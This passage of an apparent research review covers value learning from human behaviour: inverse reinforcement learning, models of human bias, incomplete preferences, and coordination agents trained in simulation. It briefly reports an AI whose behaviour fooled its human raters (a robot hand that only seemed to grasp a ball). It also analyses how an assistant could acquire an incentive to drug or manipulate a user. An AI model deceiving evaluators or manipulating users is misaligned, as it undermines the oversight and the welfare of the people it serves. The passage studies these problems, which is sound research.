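A simulated user is a labelled example in this sense, because its behaviour comes with the reward function its designers meant it to have. An advantage of the 2022 proposal is that designers can convey an assumption through thousands of such examples without stating it as a rule, though they still have to get the examples right.

Gorman and Armstrong also show how much the labels can matter. In their simulation, a system chooses one of 1,000 videos a day for a user. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences and five, such as cliffhangers, that exploit irrationalities. The probability that the user watches to the end is

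$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2},$$

where $\Delta_R$ measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and $\Delta_p$ how far it is from the user's weaknesses. Only $\Delta_R$ affects how much good the video does. A system that knew everything about its users and tried to keep them watching succeeded about 77 per cent of the time, and left them worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of −2.4. One that chose the videos users would prefer got them to finish only 46 per cent, but its average score was about +3.

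The two distances enter the formula in the same way. If users valued the cliffhangers and were tricked by the storylines, instead of the reverse, they would watch exactly the same videos. A system could therefore infer all ten numbers perfectly from viewing records without being able to determine which five it should serve.

One response is to treat both of Ben's apparent wishes as genuine. A reader of the 2022 proposal suggested that Ben might want to smoke, or at least to avoid cravings, and also want to avoid the harm. A very capable assistant could remove the cravings or cure lung cancer, while a less capable one might just keep him smoking. Treating both wishes as genuine works when the assistant can satisfy both. Otherwise it has to weigh them, and choosing the weights raises the same problem.

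The division between mistakes and desires also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose a drug would make Ana walk down the high street every evening. It might give her a new taste, or it might stop her from acting on the old one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that uncertainty about which is true may be enough to give an assistant a reason to drug her. Say leaving her alone is worth 10, and the assistant thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the drug would give her a new taste. If it did, the taste might be so easy to satisfy that drugging her would be worth 500. If it instead stopped her from acting on the old taste, drugging her would be worth 8. The expected value of drugging her is then $0.01 \times 500 + 0.99 \times 8 = 12.9$, which is more than 10.

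### People manage it somehow

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Most of us can tell when someone is angry, and know that being drunk makes people choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorem applies to people too. They conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and didn't come from observation. For this reason, Armstrong has called value learning impossible in theory but doable in practice.

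*Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* guesses that a few such assumptions would probably be enough for a machine, though more than some optimists expect. People produce a great deal of data about their values, and a system with the right basic assumptions could learn the rest from it. But people produce most of this data for other people, so they leave out what everybody already knows.

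The agreement is also weakest where an assistant most needs it. Nearly everyone would say that Ana made a mistake if she walked into a lamp post while on the phone. They would agree much less about whether Ben's smoking is a mistake, or whether someone works too hard. A training population built on shared judgements would therefore handle cases like Ana's well, but the designers would have to decide cases like Ben's themselves.

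### Looking inside Alice

Another reply is to stop relying on behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and will lose only if Bob holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, which fits two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and be judging her chances from his confidence.

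If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. Both versions make the same move here, but the code shows what each is trying to achieve, if the variable names mean what they seem to.

Armstrong argued that watching Alice longer helps only because we already interpret her behaviour in human terms. We might see how she responds when Bob flirts with her, or what she does after a glimpse of his cards. But an agent could want Bob and still act like a money-lover in every situation. We dismiss that possibility by assuming that people aren't like that.

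The problem is harder when an observer can't see an agent's beliefs, because it can't fully separate them from the agent's values. *Policy Alignment* gives the example of an agent that values love and ignores all evidence that love isn't real. The agent would make the same choices whether it was nearly certain that love is real or didn't care what happens if it isn't.

Armstrong suggested finding out how humans model one another and using the assumptions in those models. A critic asked why this should be any easier than learning people's values directly, since the assumptions are also hidden in the brain and behaviour leaves them just as ambiguous. And even if everybody who knows Ben thinks he enjoys smoking, they may all be wrong. Armstrong conceded that the assumptions are no easier to extract than the preferences. But he thought both could be extracted by someone who could look inside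 the brain, identify a person's mental model of a situation and see which outcomes that model marks as better or worse.

This gets round the theorem, which covers only behaviour, but it adds the normative assumption that those marks are what the person really wants. The critic pointed out that a brain contains models of other people, which have their own marks, so a researcher would have to decide which marks belong to the person. Even so, the critic found this the most promising approach to value learning at the time. It doesn't fit easily with training on simulated agents, because designers can show the observer everything inside a simulated user but have no equally complete record for Ben.

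### Scoring a goal by how well someone achieves it

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, has proposed a way to exclude the degenerate explanations by mathematics. The idea is that a good explanation of someone's behaviour should be a short goal that the person achieves much better than chance. One way to write the score of a reward function is

$$\text{score}(R) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi'}\bigl[V_R^{\pi'} \ge V_R^{\pi}\bigr] \;-\; K(R).$$

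Here $\pi$ is the person's policy, and $\pi'$ is a policy drawn at random, with policies that have shorter programs more likely to be drawn. The first term is large when a random policy would hardly ever do as well as the person. The second term penalises reward functions that take a long program to describe.

Suppose Ben plays chess fairly well. Describing his way of playing takes 10,000 bits, and describing what it means to win takes 100. The probability that a random policy would win as often as he does is $2^{-5000}$.

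| Reward function | How far Ben beats chance, in bits | Length, in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5,000 | 100 | 4,900 |
| Nothing | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Doing exactly what Ben does | 10,000 | 10,000 | about 0 |
| Avoiding exactly what Ben does | 0 | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Losing | about 0 | 100 | −100 |

Winning ranks far above the other candidate goals, even though Ben often blunders. The three degenerate rewards and the reversed reward all fail. Armstrong and Mindermann's setting allows any planner, but Kosoy counts a goal as Ben's only if Ben is good at pursuing it.

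That is also a normative assumption, though a natural one. It works well for chess but badly for smoking, because a person with an addiction reliably achieves something he would rather avoid. Ben is very good at getting cigarettes, even late at night and in the rain, and very bad at going without them, so the score would favour a reward for smoking.

In earlier work, Kosoy suggests handling such cases by giving more weight to what people do after they have had time to think. In her example, an agent takes a homeopathic pill when it is in a hurry but usually chooses a conventional one if it can reason about the evidence. The method infers that the agent wants the medicine that works. Tan and colleagues recommend a similar approach called *resource rationality*, which treats mistakes as the result of using limited time and mental effort well. They suggest that this may avoid the problem Armstrong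 and Mindermann found. It would at least exclude the anti-rational explanation, since nobody would spend effort on choosing badly.

If Ben books an appointment at a clinic whenever he has a quiet hour, this approach would give the appointment more weight than the cigarettes. Most people would probably agree, but the approach assumes that thinking brings people closer to what they want, and some people think at length to talk themselves into things. Armstrong and Mindermann had a different concern about a related idea, which explains apparent mistakes as sensible behaviour in the environment where humans evolved. That idea wrongly treats people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's, when they certainly differ.

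Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that anyone should solve for a utility function directly. In an exchange with Kosoy, he agreed that a system has to learn from human behaviour and that inferring goals may help. He illustrated his doubt with a committee. If its members had already reached an efficient compromise, an observer could find a weighted sum of their utilities that explained their decisions. But real committees rarely get that far, and their decisions reflect unfinished arguments. He couldn't see how a method could infer the compromise they *would* reach, except by working out how they would deliberate and following that deliberation to its end.

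He preferred to do this openly, by predicting what people would conclude if they could reflect for long enough. This is attractive partly because the system would only need to predict, which it can learn to do from behaviour. But somebody must still choose the conditions for the reflection and decide when it has gone on long enough. Ben might reach one conclusion after a month with his doctor and another after a month with his friends from the pub.

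### What if there is no single reward?

So far, we have assumed that Ana and Ben each have a reward function that an observer could find. Tan and colleagues doubt this. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. It may be that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good either, because they differ so much that the person has no common scale for comparing them.

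No reward function can represent the preferences of someone who can't rank two options. Suppose Ana can take a job abroad or stay near her elderly mother, and she can't rank the two. If she valued them equally, an extra £10 a month would make her prefer the job, because $U(\text{job}) = U(\text{stay})$ implies $U(\text{job} + £10) > U(\text{stay})$. But she would be just as torn with the extra money as without it. Tan and colleagues cite experiments in which people do have such gaps in their preferences.

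They also argue that people often construct their preferences when they need them. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several standards, such as loyalty and ambition, then tries to weigh these standards before deciding. The weighing depends on the situation and sometimes fails. An observer that sees only the decision, and represents it with a single number, misses the reasons that would help predict what Ana would endorse in a new situation.

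Spizzirri (2026) makes the same objection to assistance games in *The Specification Trap*. An assistant in such a game is uncertain which utility function a person has, but it can't represent the possibility that she has none. An observer trained on simulated users would have the same limitation if every user had a single reward function. It would take Ana's hesitation as a sign that she values the two options equally, and might accept the job on her behalf for the extra £10.

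The best answer is probably that an assistant doesn't need a complete ranking. It can keep several reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_k$ for one person, one for each thing she cares about, and prefer one option to another only if the first does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. Such an assistant could still find Ana a cheaper flight or a better carer for her mother, but it would leave the choice between the job and her mother to her. Designers could include users with gaps in their preferences in the training population, so that an observer would learn to recognise them.

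Spizzirri anticipates this answer and thinks it only postpones the problem. When the assistant has to act, it must still weigh the values, choose arbitrarily or ask. Asking about every decision isn't practical, and each reply is more behaviour to interpret. He also argues that any fixed description of values goes out of date as AI changes the world, and that frequent updates only replace one fixed description with another.

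These objections are weaker for an assistant with modest powers. It needs to ask only when its reward functions differ on something important, and many decisions can wait for an answer. Ana's answer also doesn't have to be evidence of a hidden ranking. If she had no ranking before, her choice creates one, and the assistant should respect it because the decision is hers. Tan and colleagues go further and propose that an assistant should follow standards for a good assistant that the people affected would agree on, instead of trying to satisfy anyone's preferences. They accept that learning a reward function still suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale.

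Leaving the choice to the person is itself a normative assumption, though a short one that many people share. It suits Ana's decision better than Ben's, because Ben may ask the assistant for a cigarette at midnight and then ask it at breakfast never to give him another. Somebody has to decide which request the assistant should follow.

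## What happens when the model of human error is learned or wrong

Suppose designers decide that Ben's wish to quit smoking is his real aim and that his cravings count as mistakes. Their assistant still needs a planner that predicts how the cravings affect what he does, or it can't work out how strong the wish is. The designers can write this planner by hand or fit it to data, but either way it will be partly wrong, and some errors do far more damage than others.

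### Writing the bias down

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) builds on a 2016 method by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman that infers rewards while allowing for short-sightedness and *hyperbolic discounting*. A person who discounts hyperbolically gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+kt)$ instead of the usual $\gamma^t$, which can make her change her mind as time passes.

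Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership, with $k = 1$. Buying it costs 1, exercising costs 16 one step later, and the benefits are worth 30 one step after that. At the start, the whole plan is worth

$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1,$$

so she would like to sign up and exercise. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so she would rather go home. A *naive* person doesn't see this coming, and buys a membership that she never uses. A *sophisticated* person does see it coming and keeps her money.

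If a woman buys a gym membership and never uses it, an observer who assumes she plans consistently can explain this only by supposing that she enjoys buying memberships. An observer using the naive model, in which she doesn't foresee that her preferences will change, can infer that she wanted to get fit when she signed up.

Assuming the wrong bias can mislead an observer as much as assuming none. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline after several late nights because they underestimated the work. An observer that attributes this to hyperbolic discounting instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and an assistant trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

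### Biases that reveal more than good planning

The gym example also shows why a bias can be useful to an observer that knows about it. Suppose the observer knows the two costs but not the benefit. Someone who doesn't discount at all joins and exercises if the benefit is above 17, and otherwise stays at home. The naive discounter stays at home if the benefit is below 27, joins and gives up if it is between 27 and 32, and joins and exercises if it is above 32. The observer can therefore place the benefit in one of three ranges by watching the naive discounter, but in one of only two by watching the person who doesn't discount.

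Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an observer can often learn more about what people want when they are biased than when they are rational. They simulated biased people by changing one part of the equation for the value of an action at a time. Changing the transition probabilities produces optimists or people who overestimate their control over chance events, and changing the discounting produces short-sighted people. They then ran exact Bayesian inference on 20 random decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. With enough data, the observer learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one for at least one strength of every bias except one based on prospect theory, in which losses can count for more than gains.

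In one of their examples, a rational driver merges and stays in her lane whatever speed she prefers. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, so her driving reveals that she likes speed.

All of this depends on the observer having the right model of human error. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat a systematically biased person as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. An observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise. This suggests that, when building a training population, including the right kinds of mistake matters more than getting their size exactly right.

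### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a complete list of people's biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead. They used a neural network $f_\phi$ that takes a map $w$ and a reward function $r$ and outputs a policy. Its loss measures how badly that policy matches the observed one, $\pi$:

$$\sum_i L\bigl(f_\phi(w_i, r_i),\, \pi_i\bigr).$$

If the rewards are known, we can learn how the person plans by adjusting $\phi$ to reduce the loss. If the planner is known, we can infer what she wants by adjusting the $r_i$ instead. If neither is known, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies, and the fitted model could describe someone who wants the opposite of what she wants and plans so as to avoid getting it.

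Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that the person plans in the same way on similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then infers the rewards in 1,000 others.
- **The person is close to optimal.** The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person, which tends to keep the planner near where it started.

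They tested both on simulated people in grid mazes. There were six kinds: optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident. Each came in a version that always took the action it judged best and a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule. The scores show how much of the available reward an assistant would collect by planning perfectly for the inferred reward function:

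| Simulated person | Observer assumes optimal | Observer assumes Boltzmann | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner learned from a near-optimal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Optimal, noisy | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Naive, noisy | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
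| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

On average, learning the planner gained 7 to 10 percentage points over the better of the two fixed assumptions. Shah and colleagues were still pessimistic, because the network was an imprecise planner. When they replaced it with an exact one, the score for the optimal person rose to 98.1 per cent, and they concluded that using a network lowered the score by far more than learning the bias raised it. I put less weight on that comparison than they did.

 

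The exact planner, which assumed that people were optimal, averaged 71.9 per cent across the 12 simulated people, well below both learned planners.

Without the near-optimal start, acting on the inferred rewards earned only about 3 per cent of what was available. Yet this version was the best at predicting what people would do when the walls moved. For the optimal person, it predicted 72 per cent of actions correctly, against 64 per cent for the version with the near-optimal start. A designer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that inferred much worse rewards.

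With real people, researchers know the rewards only in tasks they set themselves, such as AssistanceZero's house-building. But people may have different biases in different tasks, so a planner learned from house-building might not apply to Ana's walk home. Shah and colleagues suggested meta-learning a prior over planners as a next step, and a varied training population would provide something close to that.

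### How far a small error spreads

Any learned planner will be slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a small error in the planner can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of observed choices from a continuous range, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one.

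In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. She likes high numbers if her reward parameter $\theta$ is near 1 and low numbers if it is near 0. But when $\theta$ is near 0, she also wildly overrates an interval around 1, which is so narrow that this quirk hardly changes her overall behaviour. If the observer's model leaves out the quirk and its only data point is that she picked 1, it will infer that she likes high numbers when she actually likes low ones.

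This is a contrived case, since the quirk has to sit precisely on the choices that the observer happens to see. Hong and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, and let $\pi^*$ be the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. Then, under a condition explained below,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

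The right side averages the model's error over the states the person actually visits. Halving this average halves the limit on the *squared* error in the reward, so the limit on the reward error falls by about 30 per cent.

The condition is that both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, and $c$ measures how strongly. Roughly, as a reward rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't make her prefer vanilla again. The condition can fail even for sensible planners. In one small maze, going up is best when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

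Hong and colleagues also limit the model's error for particular biases. If the person uses a discount factor $\gamma^*$ and the observer assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the average divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this comes to 40, which is far too large to guarantee anything useful. The formula shows that the damage shrinks as the discount factors get closer, but not that it is small.

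The experiments are more reassuring. Ten people steered a simulated lunar lander towards a landing pad, and tended to crash because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then inferred the pad's position using models that ranged from a near-perfect pilot to the imitator itself. The estimates improved steadily as the model behaved more like the human pilots. However, the unknown reward was a single number, and the theorem assumes that a correct model of the person would identify her reward. The theorem therefore covers errors in a planner only after somebody has decided which behaviour counts as a mistake.

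Not every mismatch matters equally. Misjudging $\beta$ in the Boltzmann-rational model only changes the units of Ana's rewards, so an assistant serving her alone would still choose the same route. Discounting is more dangerous, even when the observer knows exactly how she discounts. Suppose Ana gives a reward one step away half the weight of an immediate one, and her decision to swim in a cold lake is worth 1 to her overall. She might hate the cold and love the glow afterwards, or love the swim and feel ill later:

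| | During the swim | Afterwards | Value to Ana, who halves the later reward | Value to an assistant that gives it a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hates the cold, loves the glow | −3 | 8 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Loves the swim, feels ill later | 5 | −8 | 1 | −2.2 |

Ana would go swimming equally often in both cases, but the more patient assistant would encourage her in the first and discourage her in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem can arise in nearly every environment where episodes have to end. In these environments, if a person's relative weight on the next step differs from the assistant's, some other reward function fits her behaviour equally well but leads the assistant to a different policy. If Ana discounts hyperbolically, the assistant also has to decide whether to serve the preference she has when she joins the gym or her later preference to go home.

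### People who are still learning

Most IRL methods would treat Ana's experiments in her first week in the neighbourhood as settled preferences. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated this mistake in a small grid world with 25 possible reward functions, each with a prior probability of 4 per cent. After seeing 181 trajectories from a learner, an observer that assumed the learner was an experienced agent assigned the true reward function a probability barely above 4 per cent.

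But people can also reveal more about what they want while they are still learning. Suppose each of two buttons gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. An experienced person has no reason to prefer either button, so an observer can't infer her favourite fruit from her choices. A beginner who gets an apple and then presses the same button again probably likes apples. In the grid world, learners were more informative than experienced agents when both chose quite randomly, but less informative when both chose reliably. As with Chan and colleagues' biases, the observer could get many details of the learning process wrong and still do reasonably well, as long as it knew the person was learning.

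These were simulations of particular learning rules. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove what an observer can infer from much broader classes of learner. The learner sees her rewards, while the observer sees only her actions. In the simplest version, she chooses among the same actions in each of $T$ rounds, and her *regret* is how much more she would have earned by always taking the best one:

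$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(r_{\text{best}} - r_t\bigr) \;\le\; f(T).$$

Here $r_{\text{best}}$ is the reward of the best action and $r_t$ is the reward she gets in round $t$. She is a *no-regret* learner if $f(T)/T$ shrinks to zero, so that her average regret vanishes. An observer can then find her best action by guessing that it is whatever she did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, these guesses lose at most $1 + f(T)$ in total reward. With $|S|$ different states, the observer guesses her last action in each state and loses at most $|S| + f(T)$. For example, if $f(T) = \sqrt{T}$ and there is one state, the guesses lose at most 101 over 10,000 rounds, or about 0.01 per round.

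The observer can't learn the sizes of the rewards this way. Suppose Ana takes the park every evening. She has no regret if the park is worth 1 and the high street 0, and none if both are worth a half. Whatever the observer guesses, its estimate of the park's value will be off by at least a quarter in one of these cases. Watching for longer doesn't reduce this error, so the total error grows in proportion to $T$.

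A learner who converges to Boltzmann-rational choice reveals more, because she still sometimes takes actions she favours less. At time $t$ she estimates the rewards as $\hat R_t$ and takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \hat R_t(a))$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that her estimates improve quickly enough for their total error to satisfy $\sum_t \|\hat R_t - R^*\|_\infty \le f(T)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward function, $f$ grows more slowly than $T$ and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest error for any action. The observer knows $\beta$ and treats the frequencies of all her past choices as if they were her final probabilities.

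Say the park is really worth 2 more to Ana than the high street, with $\beta = 1$. She tries both equally often for 20 evenings, then settles into taking the park 88 per cent of the time. After 100 evenings, she has taken the park about 80 times, and the observer estimates the difference as $\log(80/20)$, or about 1.4. After 1,000 evenings, the estimate is about 1.9, because the first 20 evenings are now only a small share of the data.

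In general, once she has tried every action, the observer's total error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{\kappa_t}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2|A|(T-1)/\delta)}{t-1}} \;+\; \sum_{t}\frac{1}{\kappa_t}\,\frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}.$$

The first sum comes from the randomness of her choices, and the second from her own early ignorance. If $f(t) = \sqrt t$, the total grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, so the average error per round shrinks towards zero. A similar limit holds with many states, if errors count more in states she visits more often. There the observer learns the relative values of actions in each state, but the ambiguity of potential shaping remains.

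$\kappa_t$ is the probability of Ana's rarest action, taken as the smaller of its observed frequency and its eventual probability. When $\beta$ is 1, she takes the high street 12 per cent of the time, so $1/\kappa$ is about 8. When $\beta$ is 3, she takes it only 0.25 per cent of the time, so $1/\kappa$ is about 400. The guarantee is then much weaker, again because someone who rarely errs gives little evidence about the size of her preferences.

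Both kinds of learner eventually discover what is good for them, but Ben may not. If he has smoked every day for 20 years, an observer that assumes he is a no-regret learner will conclude that smoking is his best action.

### What the evaluator thought she saw

People can also misjudge what others have done, which matters when an AI learns from their ratings of its behaviour. In a well-known case, evaluators watching a video of a simulated robot hand approved because it seemed to be holding a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest interpreting such feedback as a response to what the evaluators believed had happened. Their approval is then good evidence that they want the robot to grasp the ball.

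They describe each piece of behaviour by its features. If $\lambda$ lists how strongly each feature is really present, $\epsilon$ lists how strongly the evaluator believes it to be present, and $R$ lists how much she values each one, then

$$\text{true value} = \langle \lambda, R\rangle, \qquad \text{her rating} = \langle \epsilon, R\rangle,$$

where the brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. An observer that knows $\epsilon$ can work out $R$ from enough ratings, then apply it to the true features.

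Suppose a programmer gives a score of 1 to a piece of code that she believes is merely valid, but it has a security flaw that she missed. If she never notices a flaw in any of the code she rates, her scores contain no information about how she feels about flaws, and even a reward function that favours them would fit. But if she gives −2 to a second piece of code, which she believes is valid but flawed, the observer can infer that a flaw is worth −3 to her and correct the first score to −2, without anyone pointing out the flaw to her.

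This requires a very good model of what she noticed. Lang and Forré relax the requirement by allowing a more flexible model if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can, and if the ratings still leave only one answer. So far, they have only proposed building such models from large pretrained AI systems.

### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

Language models that have been told what to care about fall somewhere between simulated people, whose rewards are known but whose planners are artificial, and real people, whose rewards are unknown. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used such models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, which treats inferring preferences as a problem in inverse game theory.

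Three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, played three games about shared resources with a scripted partner. Before each game, a written persona told the model how much to care about its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. There were 23 personas with definite numerical targets, although the models saw only descriptions in words. The researchers then inferred the weights from the models' choices, using the utility function

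$$U \propto \theta_m\bigl[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\bigr] - \theta_{eq}\,|X - Y| + \theta_{env}E,$$

where $X$ is the model's own payoff, $Y$ its partner's and $E$ the effect on the environment. Alongside these weights, they estimated five kinds of imperfection: random choice that still favours better actions, completely random lapses, discounting, looking only one step ahead, and a habit of repeating or avoiding the previous action. This joint fit didn't use the targets, so the researchers could check its estimates against them afterwards.

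The estimates matched the targets fairly well, with correlations of 0.87, 0.89 and 0.92 in the three games. They separated extreme personas better than moderate ones. For example, targets of 1/3 and 1/2 for the weight on money gave average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. Estimates for the same persona were sometimes quite different from one game to another. Models told to care only about the environment had average environmental weights of 0.99 in a game about preventing a collective loss, 0.88 in one about contributing to a public good, and 0.42 in one about sharing a limited resource.

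Estimating preferences and imperfections together predicted new choices better than assuming the intended preferences and fitting only the imperfections, or assuming near-perfect play and fitting only the preferences. A model fitted in one game also usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as a model of an optimal player with the intended preferences, which suggests that some of what it estimated carries over between games.

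The failures are harder to interpret. When the environmental weight came out at 0.42, the language model may have ignored part of its instructions, or it may have cared about the environment but managed the resource badly in a way that the five imperfections didn't cover. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. Their priors favour careful planning and reliable choice, much like Shah and colleagues' near-optimal start. When the choices fit both explanations, the method therefore tends to treat a departure from the instructions as a preference.

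## Moving from simulated agents to real people

A predictor trained in simulation may have had no training data on anyone similar to a real person like Ana. Nobody can score it on how well it infers what she wants, because there is no record of her reward function to compare against. It can also take actions that were impossible in simulation, and these may reveal that it learned a different goal from the one its designers intended.

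### What the robot hand shows

The robot hand that one reader of the 2022 proposal offered as an analogy is good evidence that variety in training can help. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained controllers in simulation and then ran them on a real hand. Its software started with a single simulated environment and widened the range of variation as the controller improved. The engineers compared this with ranges they had chosen by hand. In the simpler of two tasks, the hand had to keep turning a block to new positions, up to 50 times in a row, without dropping it:

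| How the simulations varied | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic widening, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic widening, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

All three controllers scored well in simulation, so those scores were almost no help in predicting which would fail. A vision model trained without any variation was a more extreme case, misjudging the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality.

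The engineers also re-ran an older controller that had once averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. It now averaged 4.0, presumably because the hand and the simulation had changed since. They noticed the drop because they could count successes. Ana will change too, but there is no similar count to show when an agent has become worse at inferring what she wants.

Variety in training is also riskier with people than with blocks. Widening the range of physical conditions mostly adds training time, because the controller can tell which conditions it is in from how the block moves. But if designers tried to leave nobody out, they might give every simulated park lover a twin who hates the park but ends up there anyway, being bad at avoiding it. A predictor trained on equal numbers of each could do no better than 50 per cent at telling whether Ana likes the park. Designers can safely add many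 ways of behaving, but they have to decide which combinations of wants and mistakes to leave out.

### Cooking with strangers

Rabinowitz and colleagues' ToMnet predicted new individuals about as well as familiar ones, but the new individuals belonged to species it had trained on. People are a harder test, and most experiments with them use Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and score by delivering soup. An agent that practises only with copies of itself tends to develop habits that only those copies share, much like the habits that led LILA's assistants to collect the wrong objects for people.

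Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, show how severe this can be in a simpler game. Four agents start in the middle of a 5-by-5 grid and must each reach a different one of four destinations. There are 24 ways to share out the destinations, and any of them works if everyone expects it. The strangers in this table come from separate training runs of the same method:

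| Training partners | Score with copies of itself | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 990 | 77 |
| Agents from several runs, at several stages of training | 987 | 236 |
| Copies of itself and agents that avoid "blocked" states | 982 | 957 |

The last row is Kang and colleagues' own method. They penalise a training partner for coming near a chosen state, so it has to find another way to do the job. Changing the blocked state produces a partner with different habits. In Overcooked, the method gradually learns to avoid blocking states that the task depends on, such as the one where a cook picks up a plate. Imperfect partners were most useful for training when they could still make soup. In one kitchen, the score with strangers fell from 168 to 119 when the researchers chose blocked states evenly instead, and to 38 without any blocked partners.

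Forty people then played one-minute games with agents trained by each method. Kang and colleagues' agents scored highest in all five kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery.

Varying the kitchens can also help, even if the partner never varies. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with copies of itself in randomly generated kitchens (their software can make about $10^{17}$) and then tested it in 100 new ones. Agents that had trained in a single kitchen with varied or partly random partners scored zero in all 100. Jha and colleagues think these agents had learned routines like "go to the third square from the left" rather than how to cook and deliver soup.

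Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people to play in two difficult kitchens. Their agent scored higher than one trained with a population of partners, but lower than the best earlier method, which had been trained in those same kitchens. People nevertheless rated the new agent as the better partner, so the score alone did not show which agent they preferred. The new agent got out of their way more, and the researchers suggest that adapting to someone who plays badly can lower the score.

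The next step is to vary both the partners and the layouts. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained six partners in many kitchens, saved each at an early, middle and late stage of training, and then trained a new agent with all the saved versions. In a simple foraging game with a new partner and a new layout, an agent trained only on varied layouts did about half as well as theirs. In Overcooked, 73 people each played with six kinds of agent, and Zhang and colleagues' agent scored significantly higher than the rest. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) also reports better results with people in new kitchens, using a method that selects both the kitchens and the partners during training.

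Zhang and colleagues could also estimate a partner's skill from their agent's internal state. For human players, the estimate loosely matched how experienced they said they were. The agent used similar information when choosing what to do. With a well-trained partner, it dropped its onion in the nearest pot, but with a beginner it walked to a fuller pot so that at least one soup would get made.

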